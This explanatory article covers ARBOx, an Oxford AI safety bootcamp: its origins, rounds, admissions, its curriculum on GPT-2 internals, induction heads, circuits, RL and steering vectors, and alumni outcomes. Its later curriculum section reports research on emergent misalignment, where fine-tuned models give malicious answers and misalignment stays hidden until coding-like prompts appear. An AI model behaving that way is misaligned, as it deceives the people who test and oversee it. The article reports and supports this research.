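# ARBOx: the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford

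## What is ARBOx, when has it run, and who gets a place?

ARBOx, short for Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, is a free two-week course that teaches people with some technical background to build and study language models. It prepares them for work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment is the part of that field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Participants attend full time and in person. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) runs the course, using a shortened version of the curriculum from ARENA, a longer bootcamp in London. The first round ran in January 2025, two more followed, and OAISI scheduled a fourth for June and July 2026.

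Nearly all the public information about ARBOx comes from OAISI, mostly from posts it wrote to attract applicants. These posts give the dates and terms clearly, but much else about ARBOx is hard to establish.

### OAISI and ARENA

OAISI describes itself as a community of students and researchers who want to reduce the risks that advanced AI poses to society. The Safety and Governance team of OxAI, a student AI society, left to form it as an independent organisation in summer 2024. According to OAISI's *About* page, the team thought that people interested in AI safety at Oxford, especially undergraduates, would benefit from an organisation devoted to research and education in the subject. It also thought that many people at Oxford could do such work but had never come across the field or were not working in it.

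Its two stated aims follow from that: to support the existing community and make its projects and conversations more productive, and to bring in new people, "primarily Oxford students", and help them build skills. ARBOx serves the second aim, although it takes people from anywhere. In 2025 OAISI also held a weekly dinner for technical researchers, Thursday-evening project sessions with pizza, a reading group and introductory fellowships, all of which mainly suit people who already live in Oxford. The group supports work on governance (the rules and institutions around AI) as well as technical research, which is relevant to the history of ARBOx's admissions.

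ARBOx takes its teaching material from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. ARENA lasts four to five weeks and takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organisations. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next week covers transformers, the network design behind current language models, and interpretability, which is research into what happens inside such networks. The remaining weeks cover reinforcement learning (training a model by reward), testing models' abilities and behaviour, and a final project. Participants spend most of this time working in pairs through notebooks, which combine explanation, code to complete and automatic tests, while teaching assistants (TAs) help those who get stuck. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former ARBOx TA, calls ARBOx a "2-week compressed version of ARENA", and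 OAISI's own descriptions are consistent with this.

### Where the format came from

The idea of teaching future safety researchers through two or three weeks of supervised coding is older than either programme. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, designed the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), ran its first round with 28 participants and planned for about 40 in the second. According to *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, participants would spend about eight hours a day programming in pairs, plus lectures and readings. They would build many small things from a prepared curriculum and leave whole research papers for later, because small exercises show learners much sooner whether they have understood. Redwood wanted strong programmers with roughly a year of university mathematics, a higher bar than ARBOx later set.

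Groups in Britain soon reused the material. In *Apply for the ML winter camp in Cambridge, UK*, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues advertised a camp for January 2023 based on MLAB's first two weeks. That spring the same local organisation offered a fuller version, the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB). According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*, it would run from 26 March to 8 April 2023, be free, include accommodation and take 20 to 25 people, who needed no machine learning experience. ARBOx later took a very similar form.

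A small version of MLAB was also planned for Oxford that year. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* gives the original dates as the second half of September 2023, and *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB to be run in Oxford* later confirmed 23 September to 7 October. The organisers planned for just under ten participants and two or three TAs, and cut the course from three weeks to two. Four of the ten teaching days were for general machine learning (including a day writing a simple program that renders images by tracing rays of light), one for building a language model, three for interpretability and two for reinforcement learning. The organisers offered housing to anyone not already living in Oxford. This was most of a year before OAISI existed, and the organisers named no parent group, so it is safer to call the course a precedent for ARBOx than an earlier round of it.

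ARENA also descends from MLAB. In *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the program's second round, O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that they based the curriculum on Redwood's bootcamp, on a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and on feedback from their first round. They also reported that several other groups had already asked about using ARENA's material, so OAISI was not the first group to ask.

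MLAB therefore influenced ARBOx through both ARENA and CaMLAB. In *Apply for ARBOx*, the announcement of the first round, OAISI promised "a condensed variant of the ARENA syllabus" and added in a footnote that CaMLAB had inspired its own syllabus. OAISI did not say what it took from each. Most likely, the exercises came from ARENA, and the idea of fitting such a course into two weeks in a university town came from CaMLAB.

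### The four rounds

The table gives the terms as OAISI advertised them.

| Round | Dates | Deadline | Venue | What OAISI offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx1 | 6–17 January 2025 | 13 December 2024 | Oxford | Accommodation in central Oxford, meals, part of travel costs |
| ARBOx2 | 30 June–11 July 2025 | 25 May 2025 | Oxford | Accommodation in central Oxford for non-residents, lunch, possible help with travel |
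| ARBOx3 | Probably January 2026 | Unknown | Presumably Oxford | Unknown |
| ARBOx4 | 28 June–10 July 2026 (as announced) | 8 May 2026 | Trajan House, Oxford | As for ARBOx2 |

The dates for ARBOx3 are an inference. OAISI wrote in its announcement of the fourth round that it had already run three, so the third must fall between July 2025 and spring 2026. James Lester, who worked on the second and third rounds and later became OAISI's president, said in an online discussion that ARBOx "fits in the two weeks between New Year and Oxford term starting". The first round ran in that gap. January 2026 would fit both his remark and the pattern of one winter and one summer round a year, but Lester did not give a date.

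The one outside listing for ARBOx4 is in the 30 April issue of *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), a weekly newsletter from AISafety.com, which keeps a directory of events in the field. It gives the same dates and the 8 May deadline. By early December 2026, no public account of ARBOx4 taking place and no announcement of a fifth round had been found.

The calendar explains a good deal about the format. Every round with known dates covers ten weekdays and falls outside Oxford's teaching terms, when students are free and so are the students who organise it. Lester argued that this economy with time is "very important to a lot of our participants". The two weeks are not quite the whole commitment, however. A software engineer who attended in summer 2025, deco, in *deco's quick takes*, described a week of preparatory material before the fortnight in Oxford. (deco had an AI model edit the post,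 so its wording is partly the model's.)

In the same post, deco mentions "19 other people" on the course, which makes a cohort of 20. This is the best available clue to the size of a round, and it fits Lester's report of answers from 19 ARBOx2 participants. Both numbers are for ARBOx2, and other rounds may have been larger or smaller.

OAISI advertised slightly less support for participants after the first round. In January 2025 it promised everyone accommodation, meals and part of their travel costs. From ARBOx2 on, it promised housing only to people who did not live in Oxford, lunch instead of all meals, and "potential" support with travel. ARENA is more generous and covers all travel to and from London, visa costs, housing and food. It pays no stipend, and OAISI has not mentioned one for ARBOx. Participants from abroad may therefore have to pay for part of their fare and most of their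 dinners, though this is a modest sum compared with the price of two weeks' lodging in Oxford.

### The organisers

OAISI is a small student group with quick turnover, and its membership pages list people's roles in the organisation but not who ran which bootcamp. OAISI's *Current members*, from 2025, lists Nick Marsh as adviser and co-founder and Gracie Green, by then a former member, as the other co-founder. Marsh was a computer science and philosophy student on leave to work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A commenter on the first ARBOx announcement addressed the poster as "Nick", presumably Marsh, but this is weak evidence that he helped run the round.

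Rohan Selva-Radov, an undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics, was president in 2025. Lester, then a first-year master's student in economics, sat on the committee. On a later version of the page, OAISI lists Lester as president, Selva-Radov as adviser and Juliana Eberschlag, a philosophy graduate of Queen's University in Canada, as programme manager. Eberschlag posted the announcement of ARBOx4.

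Lester is the only one of the five whose work on specific rounds is documented. He says he worked on admissions, strategy and evaluation for ARBOx2 and ARBOx3, so his comments on the course are partly about his own work.

### Who gets a place

The formal requirements have barely changed. For each round whose announcement survives, OAISI asked for basic familiarity with linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices, which neural networks use throughout), Python programming, and AI safety. An introductory reading course such as AI Safety Fundamentals is enough for the last. Applicants don't have to be Oxford students, but OAISI wrote on its website, in *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, that Oxford students were "particularly encouraged" to apply for ARBOx2. It left that line out of the version it posted to LessWrong, a forum with readers worldwide.

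OAISI's description of the applicants it wants has changed more. In its first call, for ARBOx1, it sought people with "a fairly strong technical background" who had no experience of transformers or of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that traces a model's behaviour to particular internal parts. In a footnote, OAISI argued that some grounding in these subjects helps in many safety jobs outside technical research, and it particularly encouraged strong applicants who meant to work in governance.

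For ARBOx2, OAISI kept its preference for newcomers to interpretability and added one about career stage. It thought postgraduates and working professionals would be a good fit, and said it would "also consider" strong undergraduates. This order is slightly odd, since OAISI was set up with undergraduates particularly in mind. OAISI no longer singled out governance, but still said it would take people "regardless of their specific career path".

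By ARBOx4, OAISI had stopped asking for people new to interpretability. It now aimed the technical course at applicants "eager to work on technical AI safety" and counted relevant graduate or professional experience as a plus. It warned that many more applicants met the technical requirements than it had places for, but urged people who doubted themselves to apply anyway.

In its announcements, OAISI does not explain how it chooses among qualified applicants or give applicant numbers, an acceptance rate or the name of a funder. The nearest comparisons are the sister programmes. ARENA's applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an interview. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, in May and June 2026, up from roughly 370 for the round before, and 26 people completed the course. Cambridge AI Safety Hub had 125 applicants for 20 places in the round before its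 spring 2023 camp, about six for each place. If interest in ARBOx has grown similarly, OAISI's warning about competition is easy to believe, but neither programme's figures can be used to infer an acceptance rate for ARBOx.

deco's account gives some idea of the mix that came out of selection in 2025. deco had spent years writing iPhone software and was often the weaker half of a programming pair, while several partners had postgraduate experience of deep learning or careers in machine learning. So OAISI did admit people for whom most of the material was new, as its call had promised, and sat them beside others who already knew a fair amount. One participant's impressions cannot establish the proportions.

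### The stream that OAISI dropped

OAISI originally planned to run ARBOx4 with a technical stream and a new "generalist" stream for people heading into safety work other than research, careers it called "probably underrated". Generalist applicants would have needed no technical background. OAISI wanted general competence, good judgement and some serious thought about the risks of advanced AI, and it let people apply to both streams at once.

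Each day was meant to open with a guest speaker or a session led by the organisers, followed by an afternoon of group work such as a writing sprint, a short hackathon or a tabletop exercise, in which participants act out a scenario. Over the two weeks, participants would also have scoped out a larger project of their own. OAISI's provisional list of topics included forecasting and communicating AI risk, judging grant proposals, assessing job candidates and starting new organisations. None of this comes from the ARENA curriculum, so the stream would have been a new course under the ARBOx name.

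OAISI told applicants from the start that the generalist stream might not run, depending on how many people were interested and how well they fitted, and that anyone it had accepted could then defer to a future round. AISafety.com still expected both streams when it listed the course on 30 April, eight days before the deadline. OAISI later added a note to its announcement saying that it no longer planned to run the generalist stream but might do so in future, and that it would contact anyone who left their details. It gave no reason. The earlier warning suggests there were too few suitable applicants, but a shortage of staff or money is also possible. Without the generalist stream, ARBOx had only the technical course and nothing designed for people going into governance, whom OAISI had made a point of inviting in 2024.

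## What do participants learn in the two weeks?

In the first week, participants build a small language model and study how it works inside. In the second, they get a short introduction to reinforcement learning and do a project. This was the plan for ARBOx2, the only round with a public day-by-day timetable. OAISI's announcements of the other rounds describe much the same course.

### The working day

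Each day starts with a lecture on part of the syllabus. Participants then program in pairs, with TAs available to help. An expert from the field gives a short talk at lunch. OAISI planned evening socials for ARBOx4.

OAISI does not say how long an ARBOx day is, but it is probably similar to ARENA's, since both use the same kind of notebook. ARENA's day runs from ten to six, with roughly six hours of work after breaks, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Many notebooks are deliberately too long for a pair to finish in a day, and ARENA advises people to skip exercises or look at the solutions when time is short. Participants therefore usually complete only part of the material on a topic.

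The former TA who wrote that proposal recalled the ARBOx2 timetable in the discussion below it:

| Day | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Convolutional networks | Reinforcement learning |
| Tuesday | Transformers | Reinforcement learning |
| Wednesday | Induction circuit | Project |
| Thursday | Indirect object identification circuit | Project |
| Friday | Another interpretability notebook | Project |

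Convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, are a common first exercise in neural network programming. The TA could not remember the first Friday's topic but thought it was probably sparse autoencoders, which are used to split a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

A reader of OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* asked whether this was really a mechanistic interpretability course. OAISI replied that interpretability took up half the time, and RL and paper replication the other half. That fits the timetable only if all of week one counts as interpretability. Strictly, three of the ten days were on interpretability, plus a day on transformers that prepared for it. Some projects may also have been on interpretability, which would raise its share.

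### Building GPT-2 small

According to every surviving announcement, participants will build "gpt-2-small from scratch". This is the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is very weak by current standards, but it has the same basic design as later language models and runs on an ordinary laptop. Training it would take far more computing than a day's exercise allows, so "building" presumably means writing the network's code and loading OpenAI's published weights.

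GPT-2 takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second list that represents the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds 768 numbers at each position. Each of the model's 12 layers computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

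A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of 12 heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to make three shorter lists for every position: a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It then computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is 64. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of positions, and a high score means that a query and a key match well. Dividing by √64, or 8, keeps the scores from becoming so large that one position takes nearly all the weight. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix converts the result into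 something it can add to the stream.

Before the softmax, the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The whole text is present at once during training, so without the mask the model could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks them back to 768. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with every entry in its vocabulary table to get a score, called a logit, for each token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

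The size of the model follows from these dimensions. It can read at most 1,024 tokens, so it has 1,024 position embeddings.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention | 12 × (4 × 768² + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 |
| Feed-forward networks | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 |
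| Normalisation steps | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The normalisation steps rescale the stream before each part of a layer and once at the end. The output step adds no parameters because it reuses GPT-2's token table. Attention, the subject of the next two exercises, accounts for less than a quarter of the total.

Beginners may struggle more with keeping track of array dimensions than with the mathematics. Kaieda (2026), who worked through the notebooks alone and kept a log, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, reported getting stuck mostly on which dimension stood for the example, which for the position and which for the 768 numbers.

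### Induction heads

The next day of the ARBOx2 timetable covered a mechanism that lets a transformer continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. For example, if the pattern in "red lamp seven red" repeats, the next word is "lamp".

Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "lamp" to the token before it and writes to the residual stream at "lamp" that this token was "red". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "red" matches that information, so the head gives the position of "lamp" a high weight and copies "lamp" towards the output. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head uses what the previous-token head wrote.

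Researchers usually look for such heads by feeding the model a string of random tokens twice. Grammar and memorised phrases don't help predict random tokens, so a model that predicts the second copy well must be using the first.

### Indirect object identification

Induction heads also appear in the paper that OAISI gave as its example of a replication for both ARBOx1 and ARBOx2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by discarding the name that occurs twice and outputting the other. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

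To find the heads responsible, the researchers used patching. They paired each sentence with one that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, with no name repeated. They ran the model on both, then ran it on the original again with one head's output replaced by that head's output on the other sentence. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had carried information the model used. Their version, path patching, lets the replacement affect only a chosen later component, which separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

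They started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in late layers give most of their attention to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four heads in slightly earlier layers steer those three away from "John", mainly by passing on where "John" first appeared. That information comes from heads that detect repeated tokens, including induction heads, which here help mark a name as a duplicate instead of predicting what follows it.

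The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activity, the circuit still produced 87% of the original gap. They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on spotting the duplicate, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse it. The error rate on such sentences rose from 0.7% to 23%. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

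Their other tests showed how incomplete the explanation was. When they disabled all three heads that copy the name, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found mismatches almost as large as the original gap. They left the feed-forward networks largely unexplained, although the model failed at the task when they disabled all of those after the first layer.

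Later work also found the model less capable than first reported. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, which it describes as normal for GPT-2 small. The difference is probably due to scoring, since it is easier for the model to rank "Mary" above "John" than above every other token in the vocabulary. The circuit is now best treated as a historical exercise, useful to beginners because the answer and many of its flaws are already known.

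### Reinforcement learning in two days

OAISI promises only a "brief introduction" to RL and RLHF, and ARBOx2 set aside two days for it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The designer has to know how to score the result but doesn't have to know the right action in advance.

Nobody can write a formula that gives that score for a helpful answer in plain English, so in RLHF people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. The prediction then serves as the reward for the language model. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the model drifts too far from its starting point, since it may otherwise learn to produce text that the second network rates highly but people would dislike. OAISI has not said how much of this ARBOx participants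 program themselves.

### What changed by ARBOx4

The syllabus announced for ARBOx4 still included GPT-2 small and the introduction to RL, but it listed steering vectors and Emergent Misalignment instead of the IOI paper, which earlier announcements had included. The list was tentative ("We'll likely cover"), so the course may still have included the IOI exercise.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour without retraining it. One simple way to make one is to run the model on cheerful texts and on gloomy texts, average the activity at one layer for each set, and subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one. Adding the result while the model writes should make its text more cheerful. Adding too little may have no effect, and adding too much makes the model produce gibberish.

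In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a surprising effect of fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They ran the same training on comparison sets, including one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) classes the second of these sets as aligned data, even though its code is just as unsafe as the code in the original set.

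A project from ARENA's fifth round gives an idea of what a bootcamp can do with this paper in a week. For *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same 6,000 examples and asked it the original paper's eight main questions 30 times each. About 6% of the 240 answers were misaligned. They called this a small effect and noted that they had trained only one model, while the original paper had repeated the training ten times. On a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, training on insecure code had very little effect. Training on dangerous medical advice had a much stronger effect, and the model also began to attribute *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse. They wanted to try the medical data on GPT-4o too, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked it.

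Larger studies also find that the result depends heavily on the model and the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made models less aligned in all four families it tested, but its open models were also very large. The effect can be much stronger with other kinds of training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. A pair of participants who trained a small open model on insecure code could therefore see almost no effect even if they made no mistakes.

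They could also miss a real effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless data and found that the resulting models looked aligned in the usual tests. The misalignment came back when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Researchers can use steering vectors to test what has changed inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study led by a different Wang, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. The team used a sparse autoencoder to find the directions that had grown most, then steered the model along each. One of the strongest was a "toxic persona" direction. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

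This is closer to safety research than a puzzle about names is. It is also harder to do well in a few days, because participants would be working with a model they did not build and probably relying on another model to grade the answers.

### What ARENA covers that ARBOx leaves out

ARENA's programme has also changed, so the comparison depends on the date. The table compares ARENA's plan for October and November 2026 with what OAISI and the former TA have reported about ARBOx.

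| ARENA | Main topics | Known counterpart in ARBOx |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 (optional): fundamentals | PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks), convolutional networks, optimisation, backpropagation, image generators | One day on convolutional networks in ARBOx2 |
| Week 1: transformers and interpretability | GPT-2, induction heads, IOI, steering vectors, probes | Four days in ARBOx2; steering vectors announced for ARBOx4 |
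| Week 2: reinforcement learning | Basic theory, policy gradient methods, RLHF and newer ways of training language models | Two days in ARBOx2 |
| Week 3: evaluations | Building benchmarks, testing AI agents, AI control | None named |
| Week 4: final project | One week of supervised research | Three days in ARBOx2 |

The clearest gap is evaluations, which ARENA spends a week on. ARENA participants can also study AI control, which is about using models safely even if they may be working against their users. OAISI has never listed either topic for ARBOx. The former TA thought the biggest omission was an exercise from ARENA's evaluations week on "theory of impact", in which participants work out how a piece of research would reduce risk. The exercise takes half a day at ARENA, so ARBOx could add it without using much time.

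ARBOx covers less of other subjects than ARENA does. It has one day for material that fills ARENA's optional first week, although the preparatory work that deco described before ARBOx2 may have made up some of the difference. It spends two days on RL, which leaves little time for the methods that ARENA teaches in five. The same TA said that even the full ARENA course has gaps, including collecting and cleaning data, choosing hardware and tuning the settings of a training run.

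Steering vectors were already on ARENA's list in spring 2025, before ARBOx2, so OAISI could have taught them earlier. Emergent Misalignment came later. *New ARENA material* announced a notebook on it shortly before 1 March 2026, about two months before applications for ARBOx4 closed. The exercises use smaller models that other researchers had trained to show the effect, which avoids a replication where nothing happens. Learners also have to explain why a steering experiment fails. OAISI may have had this notebook in mind for ARBOx4, but it has not said which exercises it used.

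## Where did participants go next, and how much of that was due to ARBOx?

Some ARBOx participants have gone on to competitive research fellowships and to jobs at well-known AI safety organisations. OAISI has not published how many, and the few people who have discussed the question publicly disagree about how much the course helped them.

### Known destinations

OAISI (2026) gives the longest list of alumni destinations in its own announcement of ARBOx4. According to OAISI, alumni had become MATS scholars and LASR participants, others worked as safety researchers and engineers at organisations "like Anthropic, EleutherAI and Redwood Research", and some had gone on to PhDs. MATS is a fellowship that places researchers with experienced mentors. LASR Labs participants work in teams, and each team has to produce an academic paper.

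OAISI wrote this to attract applicants, so it picked the most impressive outcomes. One person may also appear in the list twice, for example as a MATS scholar and later as an Anthropic employee. If the first three rounds were all about the size of ARBOx2, roughly 60 people had attended by then, and the list would be accurate whether six or 50 of them had done these things. LASR Labs, by contrast, reports that 90% of the alumni of its earlier cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

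OAISI's page for ARBOx2 has a very similar sentence about ARENA's alumni, which mentions MATS, LASR, Apollo Research, Anthropic, METR and OpenAI. OAISI has not claimed that any ARBOx participant went to Apollo, METR or OpenAI.

The only count comes from Lovkush Agarwal, a former TA who wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* and is now a research manager at MATS. He knew of at least four ARBOx participants in selective fellowships: one in the Anthropic Fellows Program, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS. His MATS staff biography lists ARBOx among the courses he helped to teach. The proposal probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026, since Lester mentioned his own work on ARBOx3 when he replied to it.

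Lester thought that these four did ARBOx before their fellowships, in which case it could have helped them get in. One reader assumed that they had done the fellowships first, and guessed that they came to ARBOx for a fun fortnight in Oxford.

Participants themselves have said little in public about ARBOx. None seems to have mentioned it in a published biography or paper, though some may list it on a CV. The only detailed account is by deco, the iPhone software engineer who attended ARBOx2.

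### One participant's summer

deco had lost a job and had enough severance pay and savings to take time over a change of career. Machine learning was not completely new, because deco's last year of work had been on image classification. The course was hard all the same. The biggest obstacles were gaps in PyTorch, linear algebra and array operations, and in many pairs deco was the weaker partner.

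deco's partners were patient, however, and deco thought that having someone explain an unfamiliar concept was worth twice as much as struggling with it alone. The group also mattered. Studying AI safety in isolation could feel overwhelming, and deco found it inspiring to spend two weeks with people who wanted to discuss it over meals.

Afterwards, deco spent about four weeks relearning the fundamentals from ARENA's material. They went more slowly than ARENA recommends, made flashcards, watched videos and read more widely. During this time deco applied to SPAR, a part-time research programme that takes 10 to 30 hours a week for three months. While working on the application, they realised that reading and writing papers and applying for funding did not appeal to them. SPAR would also have used up three of the twelve months set aside for the career change, and deco would be in Bali for two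 of those three. They decided to look into safety engineering instead, which involves building systems and tools for researchers.

deco wanted to spend only half an hour on each post, so had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, edit the draft, and asked readers what they thought of the result. The events are presumably deco's own, but some of the neat lessons may be Claude's.

A list of fellowships would leave out deco, who decided that research was a poor fit, although finding this out early can save someone months. It is unclear how much ARBOx contributed to the decision, because deco seems to have made it while applying to SPAR, several weeks after leaving Oxford.

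### Would the four fellows have got in anyway?

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Agarwal argued that ARENA helps the field mainly through signalling, meaning that other programmes treat a place on it as evidence of ability. Agarwal's reasons were that many participants had done safety research before they came to ARENA, and that the four ARBOx participants had won fellowships after a course less than half as long.

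JamesH, who works at ARENA, was unconvinced, because people might do well after a short version of the curriculum if a structured course makes them better applicants. JamesH also thought a place at ARBOx probably impressed selectors less than a place at ARENA, which would make signalling a weaker explanation for what ARBOx's participants did next.

Agarwal then accepted that "signalling" might be the wrong word, and argued instead that ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships choose people in similar ways, so anyone who gets into ARBOx probably had a good chance of a fellowship already. This selection argument is a stronger criticism of ARBOx. If it explains the four fellowships, ARBOx made no difference to whether those participants got in, whereas signalling would mean that ARBOx did help them, though perhaps at the expense of others who were just as good.

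MATS's advice to applicants counts somewhat against signalling. MATS recommends bootcamps like ARENA as a way to improve technical skills, and says that mentors look for evidence of good research, such as publications, blog posts and open-source projects.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's main website, supports the same conclusion. It covers about 2,200 applications for summer 2026. Applicants ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had done, such as courses and research programmes, and the number of ticks barely predicted whether any mentor ranked them. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not, the number of ticks would identify the ranked applicant about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This makes it less likely that one more course on a CV gets an applicant into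 MATS, though mentors may still respect a particular bootcamp.

Selection is more plausible, but four people are too few to be sure. Suppose 40 people attended the first two rounds, half of them applied to all three fellowships, and each fellowship accepted 5% of applicants. About three people would get into at least one, even if they were no better than the average applicant and ARBOx had taught them nothing. The 5% is within MATS's own range of 4–7%, but the other numbers are guesses. Agarwal's count of four is also a minimum. Still, Lester described ARBOx's placement record as "strong", and nobody outside OAISI can check that without knowing how many participants applied.

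A better test would compare people who only just got into the course with people who only just missed out, since the two groups should be about equally able. JamesH said that ARENA had privately done something like this and found that attending made a difference for applicants near the cut-off, but added that signalling could also explain this difference.

OAISI could try the same comparison, because it turns away many qualified applicants, but its rounds are small. If it compared the ten people on each side of the admissions cutoff in each of three rounds, it would have 30 in each group. If one group got six fellowships and the other got three, that twofold difference could easily be luck.

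### What the surveys can tell us

Lester broadly agreed with JamesH. He gave the only survey results that anyone at OAISI has published, though he was partly judging his own work. Participants' average agreement that ARBOx had been helpful for "developing technical skills in ML for AI safety" was 9.15 out of 10. They agreed much less with statements about signalling, but Lester did not give those scores or say which round the 9.15 came from.

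A score of 9.15 is high even for a free course that people have just enjoyed, and it is good evidence that participants felt they had learned something. But it does not rebut Agarwal's second argument, because someone who learned a lot in those two weeks may have been likely to win a fellowship anyway. The low scores for signalling are not very informative either, because most participants cannot know at the end of a course how later selectors will react to it.

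Lester also looked at whether people with more research experience had found ARBOx less useful for their technical skills, as one might expect if they had come mainly for its prestige. If anything, they had found it more useful. He warned that participants differed in too many other ways to conclude much from this.

Lester attributed ARBOx's record to the confidence, motivation and sense of direction it gives people, which they would struggle to get from the notebooks alone. He thought these benefits probably don't grow in proportion to a course's length, so two weeks could provide a good share of what five weeks would. This would answer Agarwal's question about what ARENA's three extra weeks add if ARBOx already gives people a real boost. deco's account fits Lester's explanation quite well. But Lester based it on surveys and private conversations he did not publish, so it remains a plausible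 idea from someone who knows the participants.

He gave firmer numbers on length. Of 19 people who answered the ARBOx2 survey, 14 were happy with two weeks, five wanted longer and nobody wanted less. ARENA participants answered the same question in almost identical proportions in the summer of 2026, when 20 of 26 thought five weeks was right and six thought it too short. People seem to be content with roughly the length they signed up for, so the answers don't help much in choosing between two weeks and five.

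### What ARENA measures

Lester acknowledged that answers given at the end of a course can mislead, and said OAISI was doing a six-month follow-up. For ARBOx2, the six months would have ended in January 2026. OAISI does not appear to have published the follow-up results or a report on the impact of any round.

ARENA does publish such reports, and its latest gives an idea of what is missing. ARENA asked all 26 participants matching questions before and after the course. Afterwards, it also asked whether they had judged their starting level correctly, and how long they would have needed to learn each part to the same standard on their own. The last column of the table shows how many days ARBOx2 spent on the same subject.

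| Subject | Confidence before and after (out of 10) | Estimated time to learn alone | Days in ARBOx2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 weeks | 1 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 → 6.3 | 2.4 weeks | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 weeks | 2 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 weeks | 0 |

These are still self-assessments, but they are more useful than a single score at the end. For example, they suggest that OAISI was sensible to leave out evaluations, because ARENA's participants thought they could have learned most of that week's material alone. Those participants most valued help with reinforcement learning, which ARBOx2 covered for only two days.

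A list of where alumni went next can include jobs that the course did not help them get. Six of the 26 finished ARENA with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and ARENA credits the course or its shared office with two of those applications. OAISI has not said how many of the people on its own list already had plans like these when they arrived in Oxford.

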